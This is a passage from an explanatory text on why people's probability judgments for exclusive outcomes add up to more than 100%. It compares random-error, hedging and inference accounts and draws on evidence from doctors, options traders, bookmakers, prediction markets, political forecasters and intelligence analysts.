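Now suppose people separately judge n outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility. The true probabilities add up to 1, and each judgment adds its own d:

sum of average estimates = (1 − 2d) × 1 + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d

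With two outcomes, the sum is 1 for any d, so the model reproduces binary complementarity. Support theory assumes this result in its ratio formula, while in this model it follows from counting. With four outcomes and d at 0.1, the sum is 1.2.

The same reasoning applies to an event that covers only some of the possibilities. Judged as a whole, an event with probability p gets (1 − 2d)p + d. Split into k exclusive parts, it gets a total of (1 − 2d)p + kd. The difference is (k − 1)d, which doesn't depend on p. Splitting a rare event therefore adds as many percentage points as splitting a common one, and the distortion is much larger in relative terms. This is what happens with d at 0.05 and three parts:

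| True probability | Average estimate for the whole | Total for the three parts | Total as a multiple of the true probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 14% | 24% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 16 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 15.1% | 151 |

The total for the parts exceeds the estimate for the whole by 10 points in every row. For a one-in-a-thousand event, though, the estimate for the whole is about 50 times too high before anyone splits the event into parts. On one reading of support theory, people's estimate for the whole is too low because they overlook unnamed possibilities. Random error makes that estimate too low only if the true probability is above 50%. Below that, the estimate for the whole is too high and the total for the parts is even higher.

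The estimates for natural deaths, 58% for the whole and 73% in total for its three parts, fit this model if d is 0.075. This doesn't test the model, because some value of d will fit almost any single gap.

### Testing the model on the weather

Comparing several gaps at once is a better test. Costello and Watts asked 68 computer science undergraduates in Dublin how likely various kinds of weather were on a random day in Ireland, and analysed the answers of 66. Each student judged single descriptions, such as "cold", and combinations, such as "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy". Those two combinations cover all cold days, so the sum of their estimates should exceed the estimate for "cold" by d on average.

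Four comparisons of this kind gave excesses of 25.4, 22.5, 26.5 and 26.2 points. Two others, for which the model predicts an excess of 2d, gave 48.7 and 52.7. Support theory also predicts that the parts will exceed the whole, but not that the first four excesses will be so similar or that the last two will be about double the others.

The model also predicts that errors will cancel when a formula adds and subtracts the same number of estimates. In an earlier experiment, 83 people estimated the probability of each of two kinds of weather, of both together, and of at least one. The first two estimates minus the last two averaged 0.7 points, close to the predicted zero. In the second experiment the same formula gave −3.9 points, and another formula that should also come to zero gave 3.8. Costello and Watts average the two and get almost exactly zero, which makes the model's fit look a little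 better than it is, because the deviations have opposite signs. A later version of the model accounts for such deviations by assuming more error for descriptions that contain "and" or "or".

Students with a higher d also more often gave a combination a higher probability than one of its parts. But Costello and Watts calculated each student's d from inconsistencies in that student's answers, not from how much the student's answers to a repeated question varied. The correlation therefore shows that people who are inconsistent in one way tend to be inconsistent in another, but not that random error causes either inconsistency.

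### The heart attack patient again

The Tel Aviv doctors' estimates for the retired farmer added up to 164%. For four outcomes, the formula gives 1 + 2d = 1.64, so d must be 0.32. No average estimate could then be below 32%, yet two were. Working backwards from each average shows what the doctors would have had to believe:

| Outcome | Average estimate | True probability required if d is 0.32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
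| Dying during this hospital stay | 14% | −50% |
| Surviving the stay but dying within a year | 26% | −17% |
| Living for more than one year but less than ten | 55% | 64% |
| Surviving for more than ten years | 69% | 103% |

Three of these probabilities are impossible. The 14% is possible only if d is at most 0.14, and random error would then explain at most 28 of the 64 excess points.

Sampling error could explain some of the mismatch between the model and the data. At the bottom of the confidence interval, where the total is 134%, d would be 0.17, and an average of 14% would be only slightly too low for the model. But chance would then need to have raised the total by 30 points while also lowering the estimate for death in hospital.

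The figures are evidence against a single rate of error for every outcome. Costello and Watts assume this for simplicity and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. Doctors might make few errors about deaths in hospital, which they see often, and many more about survival ten years later, when most patients are in someone else's care. If the error rate d can differ between outcomes, the 14% and 26% are no longer a problem for the model.

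The other two estimates are still hard to explain by random error. Random error pulls average estimates towards 50% but never past it, so averages of 55% and 69% require true probabilities at least that high. Those add up to at least 124%, which is impossible for two mutually exclusive outcomes. Letting the misreading rate d differ between outcomes doesn't change this, as long as misreading is equally likely in both directions. Each average comes from about 13 doctors, so chance may account for some of the extra 24 points, but random error would explain the estimates only if chance accounted for all of them.

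The model could also allow people to mistake other cases for the outcome in question more often than they miss real ones. In Minerva-DM, an older model of memory, people count cases that merely resemble the event, which always raises the estimate. Costello and Watts point out that the estimates for an event and its opposite should then add up to more than 100%. However, the Toronto students' estimates for the same patient's survival and death added up to 99%.

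The shortened fault trees are harder to explain by random error. Costello and Watts don't apply their model to people who divide a fixed total, but suppose the students made noisy estimates and then scaled them to add up to 100. Random error would pull each share towards an equal one, 25% on a tree with four branches. Going by students' estimates on the full tree, "All other problems" should have received 47% on one short tree and 61% on the other. Random error would have left it somewhere between those figures and 25%, but it received 14% and 23%. The full-tree estimates contain error too, but the 5% that students gave vandalism there means that d was at most about 0.07. Even that much error would lower the expected shares only to about 38% and 54%.

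Random error could therefore explain much of the inconsistency in judgments about the weather, but something else must have kept the residual so small. The truth may be a mixture. *Noise and Bias*, a March 2026 talk, presents a model in which people combine imprecise but otherwise sound calculation with simpler shortcuts, and tests the model's predictions about biased probability judgments in two experiments.

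### Hedging when there are few cases

The same formula can come from caution instead of faulty memory. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suppose that a person judges a probability by recalling or imagining a small number of cases, N, and counting those in which the event happens. Taking that proportion at face value would be rash. Someone who throws one ball at a coconut and knocks it down shouldn't conclude that they will never miss. In the model, people therefore add a small number, β, to the count of successes and the same number to the count of failures. With β at 1, one success in one throw gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%, instead of 100%. On average:

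average estimate = (Np + β) / (N + 2β)

This is the random-error formula with d equal to β/(N + 2β), so it gives the same results for lists. But here d reflects hedging, and a person with few cases to go on will usually make more accurate estimates by hedging like this than by reporting the raw proportion.

The inconsistency arises because people hedge each answer separately. Adding β to both counts amounts to starting from the belief that the event is as likely as not. That may be sensible for whether a flight will be late, but if someone also starts from 50% for each of three mutually exclusive causes of delay, those probabilities add up to 150%. Zhu and colleagues describe a rule that would make average judgments consistent by adjusting the amount added to suit the event. People's judgments are not consistent, so they don't seem to use it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that adding the same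 amount for every question is simpler, since it is often unclear whether a question is about one event or a combination.

If this account is right, one reason to prefer a single judgment of an unlikely event to a total built from its parts is that a total for ten parts contains ten hedges instead of one.

The account doesn't justify the doctors' estimates. Hedging, like random error, can't push an estimate past 50%. Zhu and colleagues limit β to between 0 and 1 when they fit the model. At the upper limit, a d of 0.32 would mean that each doctor relied on roughly one remembered or imagined patient, and doctors who treat heart attacks must be able to draw on more than that.

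The two versions are hard to tell apart because they predict the same averages for simple events. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of icy weather given that it is frosty. In two experiments with students at the University of Warwick, the Bayesian sampler fit the average answers better for 40 of 59 people and 52 of 84. Costello and Watts's model did as well or better on the spread of individual answers when Zhu and colleagues allowed larger samples. The choice between the models matters for a chain of conditional steps but not for a list of exclusive outcomes.

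### What people learn from a question

People may also change their estimates because they learn something from the question itself, as when doctors take it as a hint or drivers trust whoever drew a fault tree. In Fox and Birke's studies of lawyers, a single question got a higher estimate when it spelled out the possibilities. Inference can explain this, since the longer wording gives people more information, but random error doesn't, because the event and its true probability are the same.

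Inference can't easily explain a contradiction within one person's answers. People can learn from each question they read, but once they have read them all, their beliefs should still add up. The Dublin students answered questions about every combination in random order, so no outcome stood out as the one worth asking about. Yet their probabilities for two parts of an event added up to about 25 points more than their probability for the whole. Inference is also a poor explanation for the doctor whose probabilities for the causes of one patient's chest pain added up to 290%.

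In another version of this account, people answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. Zhu and colleagues discuss two such proposals about the conjunction fallacy. The first is that people judge how likely the evidence would be if the description were true, instead of how likely the description is given the evidence. The second is that a believable detail makes the whole description seem to come from a more reliable source. People's other judgments don't fit the first proposal, and later experiments didn't support the predictions of the second. This evidence concerns combinations of events, so it bears only indirectly on lists.

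In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) left participants little to infer by telling them the total probability. All 376 people whose responses they analysed had read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single species of flea carried it, and the other read a list of seven species. Participants then rated how likely people were to catch the infection on a slider with no numbers. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 56 for the single species and 61 for the list. The list made the infection seem more likely even though both groups had been told the total, which is easier to explain by biased weighing than by inference. But an unnumbered slider measures how likely an event feels, and the same people might all have written 58% if asked for a figure.

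### Lists that make an event seem less likely

A third group in Karmarkar and Kupor's experiment saw the same seven species with a separate probability for each, such as 8%, adding up to the 58%. Their average rating was only 48. Karmarkar and Kupor argue that people who see several low figures come closer to averaging them than adding them.

In another of their experiments, one group read that a medicine caused headaches in 70% of people by acting on one protein. Another group read that it did so in 70.001%, with a second protein responsible for the extra 0.001%. The second group rated a headache less likely, at 6.9 out of 10 compared with 7.5, although the risk they had read about was slightly higher. The two groups found the information equally believable. Splitting an 86% risk into 46% and 40% also lowered the average rating, from 77 to 70, so the effect doesn't require a tiny probability.

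These people were reacting to probabilities that someone else had worked out. People who have to estimate the parts themselves usually assign them probabilities that add up to too much. So the same breakdown could raise an expert's total and then make the risk seem smaller to a reader who sees the separate figures.

A list without figures can lower an estimate too, if its examples are unlikely, as Sloman and colleagues found with uncommon diseases. Zhu and colleagues explain this by where people start searching their memory. If the question mentions cirrhosis, people begin with similar cases, which are harder to find, and so come up with fewer fatal diseases than they would unprompted. Common examples give people a better starting point. This explanation goes beyond the basic Bayesian sampler, in which only the number of cases matters.

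The probabilities people give for an event and its opposite can also add up to less than 100%, as in Macchi, Osherson and Krantz's question about whether alcohol or gasoline freezes at the lower temperature. Most people know little about either, so they may find each statement unconvincing when they see it alone. Random error can't produce this shortfall if it is equally likely in both directions. It could if people missed real instances more often than they counted false ones, but the opposite imbalance would produce the doctors' total of 164%.

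### What each explanation expects of experts

The explanations make different predictions about what happens as people learn more:

| Explanation | What expertise would change | Expected effect on subadditivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased weighing, because people forget possibilities | Experts recall more of what the question leaves out | Smaller |
| Biased weighing, because unnamed possibilities get less attention | Nothing, since experts already know the possibilities | About the same |
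| Random error | Experts misread fewer cases | Smaller, in proportion to the fall in d |
| Hedging | Experts have more cases to draw on | Smaller, but only where there are cases |
| Reasonable inference | Experts depend less on what the question suggests | Smaller where they know more than the person asking |

The hedging account gives the most precise prediction of how much experience should help. With β at 1, someone who draws on 10 cases has a d of about 0.083, and their estimates for four exclusive outcomes should total about 117%. With 100 cases, d falls to about 0.01 and the total to 102%. The Tel Aviv doctors' estimates totalled 164%, far above both figures. Few of these doctors would have followed many patients for ten years, but they would have seen plenty of patients discharged or die in hospital.

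The mechanics' advantage over the students fits every row of the table except the one about attention. The experienced doctors in Jerusalem agreed with one another no more than their juniors did. This is weak evidence against a large fall in random error with experience, though their beliefs may also have drifted apart, which would hide such a fall.

For an event that has never happened, a specialist has no more past cases to recall than anyone else. Specialists can imagine more ways for it to happen, and in more detail, but imagined cases are a reliable sample only if they come to mind about as often as they would really occur. The random-error and hedging accounts therefore give little reason to expect experts to be more consistent about such events than about familiar ones. If the event is also very unlikely, even a small d can account for most of the estimate.

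Asking experts the same questions twice, some weeks apart, would help separate the explanations. If random error is responsible, the experts whose answers vary most between the two rounds should also have the largest totals. If attention is responsible, an expert could give almost identical answers both times and still have a total well above 100%.

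## From judged probability to price: options traders and markets

Options traders can lose a lot of money if their probability judgments are inconsistent, whereas the doctors, mechanics and lawyers lost nothing. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, and its value depends on how likely the share is to pass that price. A trader who overestimates the chance of a large rise will overpay for every option that depends on one. Traders are therefore a good group for testing whether experience, financial incentives and competition can eliminate subadditivity.

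They are also harder to study, because a price is not a probability. Someone may overpay for a long shot because they overestimate its chances, or because they know the chances exactly and like long shots.

### Two ways for the parts to cost too much

Even when people are told the probability of an outcome, many act as if it were different. *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (Tversky and Wakker, 1995) discusses an experiment in which the median participant valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. Psychologists describe this with a weighting function, w, which converts a probability into the weight it carries in a decision. Typically, w is too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones.

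The two-stage model, which Fox and Tversky (1998) set out in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, combines this function with support theory. A person first judges the probability of an event, P(A), and then applies w to the result. For sums small enough that each extra dollar matters as much as the last, a bet that pays $x if A happens has this price:

price = w(P(A)) × x

Either stage can make the parts cost more than the whole. Suppose a dealer sells a bet that pays $100 if a share closes the month within a certain range, and also sells the same kind of bet on each of the three narrower ranges that make it up. The first buyer below has subadditive beliefs and prices each bet at its judged probability times $100. The second has consistent beliefs but applies a weighting curve to them, which Tversky and Wakker reproduce from an experiment with 40 people.

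| | Judged probability of the whole range | Judged probabilities of the three parts | Price of the whole | Total price of the parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted judgment | 60% | 25%, 25%, 25% | $60 | $75 |
| Distorted weighting | 60% | 10%, 20%, 30% | $50 | $67 |

A researcher who saw only the prices could not tell which kind of buyer had paid them. Ordinary caution can't explain why the parts sell for more in total than the whole, because it has the opposite effect. If someone values money by its square root, a 60% chance of $100 is worth $36 to them, while three separate 20% chances are worth $4 each, or $12 in all.

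Asking the same people to price bets with stated chances separates the stages, because such bets require no judgment of probability. Any distortion in those prices comes from the second stage.

### What the options traders did

Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, made this comparison with professional options traders. They first gave the traders bets with stated chances. Some questions showed two bets, one with an amount missing, and the trader filled in the amount that would make them equally attractive. The traders also priced bets that paid $150 with chances from 10% to 90%. They priced these at expected value, as textbooks recommend, so a 30% chance of $150 was worth $45.

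Fox and colleagues then offered the traders bets that paid out according to the future prices of various stocks, without telling them the probabilities. The traders named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet and judged the probabilities of the events the bets depended on.

These prices were not consistent with any single set of probabilities. An event added more to the price when it turned an impossible win into a possible one, or a possible win into a certain one, than when it made a possible win more likely. Tversky and Wakker call this pattern bounded subadditivity. For an event A, and a separate event B that leaves some other possibilities open, it has two parts, where W is the weight that an event carries in the price:

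W(A) ≥ W(A or B) − W(B)

1 − W(not A) ≥ W(A or B) − W(B)

The first inequality is ordinary subadditivity with one term moved across. For judged probabilities, the second follows from the first if an event and its opposite add up to 100%, although it looks like a separate finding about certainty. Suppose a trader gives A 20%, B 30% and "A or B" only 40%. Adding A to a bet that cannot otherwise win raises the judged chance of winning by 20 points, but adding it to a bet on B raises it by only 10. The trader gives "not A" 80%, so adding A to that bet, which makes the win certain, raises the chance by 20 points again. A trader who discounts unnamed possibilities will therefore seem to care specially about certainty and impossibility, even with no particular feeling about either.

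Fox and colleagues attribute the subadditivity of the traders' prices to this first stage, the judgment of probability. When told that a bet had a 30% chance of paying, the traders had priced it at 30% of the payoff, so their weighting function was apparently linear and could not have made the prices of an event's parts add up to more than the price of the whole. The traders' own probability judgments were also subadditive.

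The argument assumes that traders price a bet the same way whether they estimated its 30% probability themselves or were told it. People don't always do this, and Tversky and Wakker mention that they sometimes prefer to bet on known chances rather than unknown ones. The evidence that the traders' beliefs are subadditive doesn't depend on this assumption, because the traders judged the probabilities directly, not through prices. The assumption is needed only for the claim that those beliefs account for the whole distortion in the prices.

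### A correction, and traders who differ

Three years later one of the researchers corrected part of the analysis. Fox and Wakker (1999) point out in *Value Function Elicitation* that the fill-in questions alone do not show that traders value money in proportion to its amount.

A hypothetical question shows the difficulty. One bet gives a one-in-six chance of $50 and a one-in-six chance of $20. The other gives a one-in-six chance of $40 and a one-in-six chance of an amount the trader must choose to make the two bets equally attractive. A trader who goes by expected value writes $30. In the later version of prospect theory, the larger prize gets the weight of a one-in-six chance, and the smaller prize gets only the extra weight from raising one in six to two in six. On the curve in the table above, those weights are about 0.20 and 0.12. Someone with that curve who valued every extra dollar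 equally would write about $37. But if each extra dollar mattered less to them than the last, by just the right amount, they would write $30, the same answer as the trader who doesn't distort probabilities.

Fox and Wakker think this coincidence very unlikely. On the two fill-in tasks, 75% and 80% of the traders answered according to expected value, and two distortions would have to cancel exactly for every one of them. The same traders also priced the simple $150 bets at expected value. To test how much the main result depends on the assumption about the value of money, Fox and Wakker supposed that the value of $x is x raised to some power. The traders' weights for familiar stocks remained subadditive in both samples for any power from 0.01 to 1.72. The finding about judged probabilities needs no assumption about the value of money.

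The more serious doubt is whether other traders also price stated chances correctly. Mattos, Garcia and Pennings (2007), in *Insights into Trader Behavior*, note that the bets in the 1996 study were all for gains of no more than $150, which may explain why the traders valued money in proportion to its amount. They ran their own experiment, with losses as well as gains, on traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, most of whom dealt in grain. Their preliminary finding was that most of these traders overweighted small stated chances and underweighted large ones. Fewer did so when they had to judge the chances themselves.

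So professional trading doesn't reliably remove the second distortion. The options traders may have priced stated chances well because they routinely calculate expected value at work, or because the stakes were small. Either way, their case is unusually informative because they used a correct method to turn probabilities into prices, but the probabilities themselves were inconsistent.

In the options market, it is hard to separate how investors judge a probability from how they weight it. Stork (2016) and his co-authors studied calls on individual US stocks that pay off only if the share rises well above its current price. They found that these calls tend to be overpriced, and they attribute this to investors overweighting small probabilities, as people do with lottery tickets. But the calls would also be overpriced if investors overestimated the chance of a big rise and weighted it correctly.

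### Bookmakers' odds and bookmakers' margins

Bookmakers also risk money on their probabilities, and they take bets both on a football team winning and on the exact scores by which it could win. *How to Be Incoherent and Seductive* (Ayton, 1997) compared the odds British bookmakers gave for each. The odds for a general result implied a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities implied for the scores that made it up, and the gap grew with the number of scores.

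Bookmakers build a profit into their odds. Decimal odds of 4 return $4 for a winning $1 bet, so they imply a probability of 1/4. A bookmaker who offered odds at the true probabilities would break even, so the implied probabilities for a match normally add up to more than 100%. For the 2014 World Cup final, the bookmaker William Hill's odds implied 43.5% for Germany, 30.8% for a draw and 29.4% for Argentina, a total of 103.7%. The excess is the bookmaker's margin, and it would exist even if everyone's beliefs were consistent.

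The size of the margin varies with the kind of bet. Newall (2015), in *How bookies make your money*, collected odds from three large British bookmakers throughout that tournament:

| Bet | Average total of implied probabilities | Share of the stake a bettor should expect to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who wins the match | 105% | 5% |
| Exact score | 128% | 22% |
| Who scores the first goal | 148% | 32% |

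The number of outcomes does not by itself explain these differences. *The Book Balancing Myth*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Karl Whelan (2026), describes bookmakers as estimating a probability p and then offering odds of (1 − m)/p, where m is the margin. Each implied probability is then p/(1 − m), and the total is 1/(1 − m), or about 105% for a 5% margin, whether there are three outcomes or 30. For the total to reach 128%, the bookmaker must take a bigger margin on exact scores or overestimate their probabilities.

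Support theory suggests that the margin is bigger because bettors overestimate the probability of each exact score and so accept poor odds on it. Newall's survey of advertising suggests that bookmakers understand this. About 91% of the advertisements he recorded on television and in shop windows were for complex bets with large expected losses, and fewer than 3% were for the plain match result. He thinks the choice of which bets to advertise fits a different bias better, because bookmakers mostly promoted outcomes that match people's picture of a game, such as a star player scoring first. Support theory doesn't predict which specific outcomes people will overestimate most.

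A bigger margin also doesn't require any error in judgment. Research on sports betting has generally found that bettors lose more on long shots than on favourites. *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2023) shows that this can happen when gamblers disagree about the chances and bookmakers dislike risk. Dividing "Germany wins" into exact scores replaces a favourite with many long shots, so it would raise the total even if neither side misjudged anything.

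Ayton's figures for horse racing have the same ambiguity. The total for a race rose with the number of horses. Ayton counts this against support theory, because the 1994 version implied that people would judge an explicit list consistently. But either random error or a wider margin on outsiders would produce the rise, so the odds are weak evidence about how bookmakers judge probability. Asking bookmakers for probabilities as well as odds, as Fox and colleagues did with the options traders, would be more informative.

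### Prices that have to add up to a dollar

A prediction market has no bookmaker. On Polymarket, the platform in several recent studies, people trade claims that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and the price of a claim serves as the market's estimate of the probability. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) describes what keeps these prices consistent. Each question has a "Yes" claim and a "No" claim, and exactly one dollar backs every pair. If the two cost 95 cents together, anyone can buy both and be certain of receiving a dollar. Taking a certain profit from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage, and it tends to remove the inconsistency.

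*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) sets out the longer calculation needed for three or more outcomes. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and the "Yes" claims cost 45, 35 and 26 cents. They total $1.06, which is what we would expect from traders who overestimate each possibility they consider. The matching "No" claims cost about 55, 65 and 74 cents. "No" on A and "No" on B together pay $1 if A or B happens and $2 if C happens, the same as a dollar plus a "Yes" on C. But the two "No" claims cost $1.20, while a dollar plus a "Yes" on C is worth $1.26. A trader can buy the two "No" claims, exchange them through Polymarket for a dollar and a "Yes" on C, sell that claim, and keep six cents without waiting for the result.

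Polymarket's conversion works in only one direction. If the three "Yes" claims totalled 94 cents, a trader could buy all of them and be certain of receiving a dollar, but would have to tie up the money until the event was settled, perhaps for months, to gain six cents. We should therefore expect totals above a dollar to disappear faster than totals below it. This means the platform's rules are most effective at removing the excess that subadditive traders would cause.

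*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) found inconsistent prices on Polymarket. In some cases a trader could buy a guaranteed dollar for less than a dollar, and in others a trader could sell one for more. Subadditivity predicts only the second kind. The first kind must have another cause, such as one price changing before the others when news arrives, and that could also explain many cases of the second kind.

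Some apparent inconsistencies offer no profit either. Traders offer to sell at a slightly higher price than they offer to buy. If the selling prices for three outcomes are 41, 31 and 31 cents and the buying prices are 39, 29 and 29, the selling prices total $1.03 and the buying prices 97 cents. Nobody can make money from either total, but someone who added up the selling prices might mistake the three extra cents for a bias, as they might with a bookmaker's margin.

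### What arbitrage leaves alone

Arbitrage makes the prices on a list add up to a dollar, but those prices can still depend on how someone drew up the list. The doctors' estimates for the actress with abdominal pain added up to 100% on both lists, but their estimate for gastroenteritis was half as high on the longer one.

Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for the same effect in markets. They describe it as a pull towards equal shares: with N outcomes on a list, people's estimate for each one moves towards 1/N. If λ is the strength of the pull and p the probability someone would otherwise give, then:

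price = (1 − λ)p + λ/N

These prices sum to exactly 1 over the whole list, so an arbitrageur has nothing to correct. Suppose a range of results should be priced at 30% and λ is 0.2. As one of three ranges on a list, it is priced at 24% + 6.7%, or about 31%. If the organiser splits it in two, so that the list has four ranges, the two halves together are priced at 24% + 10%, or 34%.

The researchers ran two experiments, a two-hour laboratory market and a market on basketball and football results that lasted several weeks. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, a summary of the research, gives an example from the 2006 basketball play-offs. One group traded separate claims on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 games and 8 to 11 games, while another traded a single claim on 4 to 11. The first group's two prices added up to more than the second group's price.

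Sonnemann and colleagues also examined existing markets. In 153 markets that Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs ran on economic statistics, prices showed signs of the same pull towards 1/N, although the traders were well-informed professionals. Betting on 6.3 million racehorse starts between 1992 and 2001 also showed signs of it, as bettors overrated long shots more in smaller fields. A pull towards 1/N would have this effect, since an equal share is 20% in a field of five and only 9% in a field of eleven. The comparison has to be between horses with the same real chance of winning, because it is easier to beat four rivals than ten.

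Sonnemann and colleagues concede that a specialised theory might explain the result of any one study, but argue that no single alternative explains all four. This argument is weaker than it seems, since different markets may well have different quirks. The two experiments are stronger evidence than the market records, because the researchers chose the lists themselves. More recent work also supports the effect in individuals. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of the early experiments on lists with 603 Americans recruited online. They counted the replication as mostly successful, but the effects were weaker than in the original.

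In the basketball market, each group could trade only the claims on its own list. A trader with access to both lists could have bought the claim on 4 to 11 wins and sold the two narrower claims together for more. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* calls this combinatorial arbitrage, because it spans several markets, and reports that it also occurs on Polymarket. This is harder than adding up the prices on one page, because the trader has to notice that two questions, perhaps worded differently, cover the same outcomes, and both markets have to be open at the same time.

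Noticing that claims are overpriced may not be enough to correct their prices either. *Behavioural Effects and Market Dynamics in Field and Laboratory Experimental Asset Markets* describes a laboratory market in which half of the participants realised that the claims were overpriced. The prices formed early, mostly from participants' beliefs before trading began, and then stayed about the same until the market closed.

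## Imagined scenarios and forecasting skill: political experts, analysts and superforecasters

Unlike options traders, experts on world politics usually don't have rivals who profit from their mistakes, and few people go back to check how likely they said a war or a coup was. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts from political scientists, economists, journalists and government advisers over about two decades, checked them against what happened, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

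According to a summary by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, the book found little evidence that experts as a group beat amateurs or algorithms, but some experts consistently did better than others. Tetlock attributed the difference to how they thought and borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big theory, while foxes draw on many smaller ideas, criticise their own conclusions and accept that politics is complicated.

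In his notes on *Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins reports that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. A forecaster who discriminates well gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. But neither measure tests whether a forecaster's probabilities add up, and the foxes were weak on that.

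### Imagining how it could happen

Tetlock asked experts to judge the probabilities of several possible futures for a country. For Canada in the 1990s, these included Quebec staying in the federation and Quebec leaving it. The experts then imagined in detail how each future could come about, and judged the probabilities again. Only one of the futures could happen and together they covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have totaled 100%. After the exercise the totals rose above 100%, and the foxes' totals rose more than the hedgehogs'.

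An invented example shows how this can happen without any single step looking unreasonable. An expert starts with 60% for no change, 25% for a looser federation and 15% for secession. While working out how secession could happen, through a referendum and then a failed negotiation, the expert thinks of new evidence and raises the 15% to 25%. Working out the route to a looser federation leads the expert to raise its probability from 25% to 35%. Each increase would be fine if the expert took the same ten points from the other futures, but otherwise the total is 120%.

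Foxes are more exposed to this because they take each story seriously. According to Collins, when real events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% of the distance that the rules of probability required, while hedgehogs moved theirs 19%. The same responsiveness may work against foxes when the evidence is a story they have just made up. A hedgehog who is sure that federations don't break up can imagine a referendum in Quebec and still find a reason why it would fail.

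A total near 100% therefore isn't always a good sign, because a hedgehog can reach it by refusing to consider possibilities that don't fit their theory. CXO Advisory's summary lists totals above 100% as the danger of open-mindedness, but it also puts open-minded experts among the best forecasters. In Tetlock's results, the people who were generally more accurate were also easier to push into giving inconsistent probabilities.

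### Past crises that could have ended differently

Experts also make such judgments about the past, when they argue over whether a war was avoidable. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) studied professional observers of world politics. A covering law is a general rule meant to explain particular cases, such as the claim that nuclear weapons deter nuclear powers from fighting each other. Experts who were strongly committed to such a law and liked to settle on an explanation were more likely to reject the idea that an outcome they had already explained had almost turned out differently.

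Tetlock and Lebow had some participants divide the violent ways the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended into kinds, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean and fighting that spread beyond it. These participants gave violent endings a higher probability than participants who judged them as a single category. The effect is the same as in the studies of lawyers, but here everyone knew the outcome of the event.

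The higher figure is less clearly the mistake here. People who know how an event turned out tend to see the outcome as more inevitable than it was, so a historian who thinks carefully about the ways the crisis could have led to war may be correcting a real bias. The crisis happened only once, so the figures can't be checked against a frequency. But if the probabilities given for war and peace on the same day add up to more than 100%, the correction has made at least one of them too high.

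### Intelligence analysts and four hypotheses

Intelligence analysts often weigh rival explanations of the same evidence. David Mandel had earlier found that students' forecasts of terrorism were strongly subadditive. On average, their probabilities for attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by anyone else summed to 2.4 times their probability for terrorism in general. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) then tested 50 British intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*.

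The analysts read about a region with four tribes. Two were friendly, with 20% and 45% of the population, and two were hostile, with 5% and 30%. They then received 12 facts about a detained man, such as his age and the languages he spoke, with the share of each tribe that had each feature. The analysts gave the probability that he belonged to each of the four tribes, then the probabilities that he was friendly and that he was hostile.

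Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had just trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and used it on the task. The other half used whatever approach they liked. In ACH, which American and British government handbooks recommend, an analyst draws up a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ranks first the one with the least evidence against it.

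The first two rows below give the analysts' results. For comparison, the other three show what anyone would have scored by following a simple rule. The error is the average distance from the correct probabilities. Mandel and colleagues calculated those probabilities by treating the 12 facts as independent within each tribe.

| Answers | Total for the four tribes | Total for friendly and hostile | Average error per tribe |
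| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts with no set method | 154% | 98% | 21 points |
| Analysts using ACH | 177% | 95% | 26 points |
| 50% for every question | 200% | 100% | 25 points |
| 25% for each tribe | 100% | 100% | 13 points |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 100% | 100% | 10 points |

Both groups show the pattern that support theory predicts, even though the analysts answered the four questions about the tribes one after another on the same page. Mandel and colleagues therefore expect worse totals in real analysis, where the connections between judgments are harder to see.

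The error in this case was mostly in the separate estimates for the four tribes, which added up to far more than 100%. The probabilities for the two broad groups added up to about 100%, but that does not show that each was correct. Probabilities of 90% for friendly and 10% for hostile would also add up to 100% and would be badly wrong.

The third row suggests an explanation other than discounted alternatives. Analysts who had no idea may have answered "fifty-fifty" to every question, which produces a total of 200% for four tribes and exactly 100% for two groups. Such answers would have moved the averages towards the pattern that support theory predicts, even if those analysts didn't give the unnamed tribes too little weight. Mandel and colleagues gave these answers very little weight in one of their calculations. The average totals don't show how many analysts answered this way.

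ACH did not make the analysts' probabilities more consistent. The ACH group's total for the four tribes was higher than the other group's, but with 25 people in each group the difference could be chance (p = 0.13). On a test that combined the tribe and group judgments, the ACH group was again further from consistency, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). ACH did help analysts recognise which facts were useful. Their ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with the correct ones, compared with 0.17 for the other group, but they made no better use of those facts.

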